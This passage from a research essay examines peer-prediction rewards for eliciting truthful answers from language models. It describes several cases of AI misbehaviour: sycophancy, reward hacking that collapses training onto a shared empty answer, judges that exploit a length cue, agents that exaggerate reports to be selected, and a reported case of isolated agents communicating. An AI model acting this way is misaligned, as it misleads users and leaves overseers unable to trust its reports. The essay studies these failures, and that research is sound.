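In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used BTS to train models to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to adapt their answers to what the user seems to believe. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a statement of a user's opinion. For every training question, the model produced 64 answers, each with a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". They treated the 64 answers as a small survey, calculated a BTS score for each and trained the model to make the better-scoring answers more likely.

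Sycophancy was measured as the share of 100 test questions on which the model's answer changed when the user's statement was added. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, changed 23% of its answers before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The table compares these changes, in percentage points, with those from other rewards.

| Reward | Change in answers flipped | Change in accuracy under pressure |
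|---|---|---|
| Full BTS score | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust BTS | +11 | −13 |
| Robust BTS with a fixed total payment | 0 | −5 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |

Training with BTS did about as well as training on the correct answers, even though BTS never used them. Robust BTS, which has the stronger proof for small groups, did not help. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that a reward reduces sycophancy if it gives higher scores to rarer answers, as BTS and the Peer Truth Serum do. But Robust BTS also compares each answer with only two others instead of the whole group, which makes its scores much noisier, and that noise alone could explain why it did not help.

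The prediction score's success is harder to explain, because that score doesn't depend on the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues raise the possibility of an announcement effect. The BTS prompt offered the model a reward for answers more common than expected, and this may have discouraged it from simply agreeing with the user. But an announcement effect can't explain all the results, since the Peer Truth Serum worked with a prompt that asked only for an answer.

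The results are also less general than the headline figures suggest. Mytsyk and colleagues ran each experiment once, so a difference of a few points between two rewards means little. On the same true-or-false questions, three of the four other models they trained hardly changed, though one of those three had flipped only 10% of its answers before training, so it had little room to improve. Training SmolLM3 on artificial examples with correct answers cut flips to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation. BTS is therefore most useful where correct answers are scarce. Since it rewards a model for reporting what it believes, it would also preserve any false beliefs.

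### Judges that score one another

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had three models with about 7 billion parameters each judge whether another model's answers were correct. Their scheme rewards judges for agreeing in an informative way. For each pair of judges, a computer counts the answers that both called correct (A), that both called incorrect (D), and that they disagreed about in either direction (B and C). It then calculates

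A × D − B × C

for two separate batches of answers and multiplies the results. If a judge calls every answer correct, the result is zero. Over ten rounds, the computer shifted each judge's verdicts towards those that earned more, without retraining the models.

The judges' majority vote became more accurate. On one set of hard science questions it reached 87.0%, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method, and on a broad test of knowledge it reached 70.7%, compared with 60.0%. Much of the improvement came from the two weaker judges, whose accuracy on the science questions rose from below 60% to about 86%, while the strongest judge's rose only from 83% to 85%. On graduate-level questions with four options, the vote was right 22.5% of the time, which was better than the alternatives but below the 25% expected from random guessing. The scheme may help weak judges learn from a strong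 one, but it is of little use when none of them can answer the questions.

### The failures compared

The table gives a judgement on each human failure for the two uses of a score. Even the judgements based on experiments may not hold for the leading models of late 2026, because the training experiments used far smaller ones.

| Failure | Score announced to a model | Score used in training | Basis |
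|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the payment | Likely, but varies by model | Much less likely | Experiments; the mathematics of training |
| Pull towards 50% | Unknown | Unlikely | Analogy; the mathematics of training |
| Empty agreement | Likely if agents can coordinate | Very likely if agreement alone pays | Analogy for announced scores, experiments for training |
| Shared mistakes | Likely | Likely | Experiments on shared errors; analogy for their effect on scores |
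| Saving effort | Possible | Likely where a cheap cue pays | Mostly analogy |
| Disbelief in the announcement | Possible | Does not apply | Analogy |
| A stake in the answer | Likely | Likely if the stake is part of the reward | Experiments for announced scores, analogy for training |

### Misunderstanding and the pull towards the centre

Students in the urn experiment reported less accurately when they saw the payments, whereas models chose better-paying reports when they saw them. These results may differ partly because the students had to combine two chances of winning themselves, while the models were given the combined figure. Models also did much worse when they had to work out the best report from a description.

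However, a clearer display can increase exaggeration. Zhou and colleagues gave their agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report. Under the Brier payment, 75.3% of agents exaggerated enough to cross the cutoff, compared with 51.6% in the experiment without the tool. The tool had made it easier to see that exaggerating raised the expected payoff. When Zhou and colleagues also subtracted the value of being selected, so that honest reports had the highest expected payoff, only 2.1% crossed the cutoff.

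Training removes most of the problem because the model doesn't have to interpret anything. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward that equals 1 if the model's chosen option was right and 0 if it was wrong, minus the probability the model gave that option. This adjusts the model in exactly the direction that lowers its Brier score, but only on average. Near the true probability, the incentive is as weak for a model as it was for the students, so noise in the rewards can outweigh it. This may be one reason Robust BTS failed as a training reward.

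None of these experiments gave a model a known chance, such as 80%, and asked it to report that chance with and without a description of the payments. They therefore can't show whether announcing the rule pulls models' reports towards 50%. In training, overconfidence is the larger danger. *Narrow Decision Models* predicts that rewarding a model only for correct answers will make it overconfident, because the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option.

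### Empty agreement

Players in the candy game had to notice what their partners were doing and decide separately to join in. Copies of a single model don't face this difficulty in training, because an adjustment that makes one answer more likely does so for every copy at once. A truthful equilibrium offers less protection in this case, since it only deters individuals from changing their answers on their own.

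Some developers already train models by output agreement. The model answers a question many times, and each answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that this failed for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. When asked how much sugar a solution needed, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Because all its attempts gave the same answer, each earned the full reward.

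*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a similar collapse, in which a model produced almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement among a model's answers rose faster than under training on true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

Rewarding agreement doesn't always end this way. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority votes can push training in much the same direction as verified answers, even when some of the votes are wrong, though it says that when such training works is still unsettled. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that models can improve at first and collapse later. The result depends heavily on the model's initial answers. If 60% of its answers to a question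 are wrong in the same way and 40% are right, a wrong answer matches other answers more often and gets more reward, so it becomes even more common. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that making the model try all answers more evenly can keep the right one from vanishing but can't overturn a wrong majority.

BTS could reverse the result in this example. If the copies had predicted 75% for the wrong answer and 25% for the right one, the right answer would score ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and the wrong one ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. This works only if the predictions are reasonably accurate. When Mytsyk and colleagues dropped the prediction score, nothing kept the predictions accurate, and the model collapsed onto a single answer. Another model collapsed even under the full score. When all 64 answers are the same and the copies predicted this, BTS gives every answer a score of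 zero. Because the scores are equal, training doesn't move the model away from the pattern.

None of these experiments repeated the candy game with models, so we can only reason by analogy about whether finished models would settle on empty answers in a game with announced payments. Copies of a model might well do so sooner than people, because they would probably find the same answer obvious and each could guess this about the others. An organiser also cannot safely assume that isolated agents will not communicate. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

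### Mistakes that copies share

Agreement is good evidence only if the people who agree would have made different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters. If three forecasters are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging their forecasts reduces the expected squared error by 53%. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging reduces it by only 15%, and adding more models with the same accuracy and correlation could not reduce it by more than 23%. The comparison with people is rough because the human figures come from other studies, and some outcomes surprise everyone.

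Multiple-choice tests show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, though some of those answers must have been lucky guesses.

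Using models from different companies only partly prevents shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that related models made more similar mistakes, but two models with no known connection still gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, so shared mistakes may make up more of the remaining errors as models improve.

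The proofs behind peer scoring don't handle shared errors well. Chen and colleagues assume that judges' errors are independent given the truth, on the grounds that the judges work separately. But judges that work separately can still have learned the same falsehood, and two of the three judges in their study came from the same Qwen family as the model being judged. Qiu and colleagues tried harder to rule out mere similarity. They used models from three families and made half of the models deceptive, and small experts could still tell honest answers from deceptive ones. This result is encouraging about deliberate deception, but it doesn't help with an honest error shared by all the families, because each model's wrong answer would make the others' easier to predict.

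Both people and AI agents share misconceptions. Among people, the surprisingly popular method can overcome some of them because a minority knows both the right answer and the common mistake. Copies of one model have all learned from the same data. Their answers can still differ by chance, but a copy that disagrees for that reason has no better information than the others.

### Saved effort and borrowed answers

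Training will keep a shortcut that earns the same reward as careful work, so a model can stop doing the work even though it doesn't get bored after grading ten quizzes. The model that wrote nearly random text before its stock answer had in effect done this, because its reward didn't depend on the work.

AI agents are more likely to rely on a superficial cue, such as the length of an essay, than to give the same answer to every question, because schemes that penalise identical answers can still reward agreement based on a cue. Chen and colleagues' scheme for judges is an example. Suppose half the answers are correct and two judges who read them carefully are each independently right 80% of the time. Both will say "correct" for 34% of answers and both "incorrect" for another 34%, and they will disagree in each direction 16% of the time. The formula gives 0.34² − 0.16², or 0.09. If both judges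 instead call every long answer correct, and half the answers are long, it gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. After the values from two batches are multiplied, judging by length scores nearly eight times as high as careful reading. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but training that sampled both strategies would reinforce judging by length.

Human workers can now get a shared cue by asking a language model. Under the Peer Truth Serum, workers who all copied one model's verdicts would always match each other, so they would earn more than careful readers, just as graders who go by essay length would.

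Employers hire several graders so that their mistakes cancel out, but this doesn't work if the graders all copy the same model. If the model is right 90% of the time and graders who read the work are each right 80% of the time, a grader who copies hands in better grades than one who reads. But a majority of five independent readers would be right about 94% of the time, while five graders who copy the model would still be right only 90% of the time, and their unanimous verdict would look more reliable than it is. Checking some of the grades against an expert's would not catch the copying, because copied grades would pass more often than honest ones.

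The loss is greater when only the respondent knows the answer. A model can write a plausible opinion of a restaurant, but it hasn't eaten there. If several respondents submit model-written opinions, a peer-based scheme may reward them for agreeing while the one person who had a bad meal loses money. These conclusions are inferred from the payment formulas and from how people used other shortcuts, not from an experiment that paid workers by one of these schemes and observed whether they used a model.

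### Announcements that need belief

Most BTS experiments with people relied on a promise that honesty would be rewarded, and no one has cleanly separated the effect of that promise from the effect of the formula. The two are easy to separate with models, because a researcher can train a model on BTS scores without mentioning them, or describe BTS to an already trained model without calculating any scores. Mytsyk and colleagues came close to the first approach with the Peer Truth Serum, and its success is better evidence that such a formula can work by itself than most of the human experiments provide.

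It is less clear that the promise alone would work. Zhou and colleagues' agents changed their reports when the prompt described payoffs, so models can act as if announced payments matter. That doesn't show that they would believe a claim they can't check, such as that an algorithm can detect lies. A model also has less reason to respond to the promise than a person, who can at least expect to receive the bonus. On the other hand, a model that starts each conversation afresh can't remember that earlier promises weren't kept, so it would not lose trust as quickly as people who take surveys every week. A later model could still learn about such promises from published research. This is reasoning by analogy, since none of the experiments with finished models compared a believed promise with a doubted one.

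### A stake in the answer

The business owners in Amravati could help a friend or relative win a grant, and some UMA voters had bet on the result they were voting on. Agents that compete to be selected also have a stake in the outcome, which led them to exaggerate in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Their remedy, subtracting the value of selection from the payment, works only if the organiser knows that value. In a simulation where a computer always chose the best-paying report, when the assumed value was off by 5%, only about 15% of tasks ended with the selection that honest reports would have produced. A payment rule that also charged agents for displacing others raised this to 46.5%. An organiser can calculate the value of a reward she hands out herself, but not what an agent's owner might gain from a sale or a contract.

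An owner can also run many agents, much as one person can hold several wallets on UMA. Extra copies of an agent cost little, and a peer-based score would count their matching answers as independent support. It would be sensible to choose peers from different owners, but the organiser would need to know who owns which agents.
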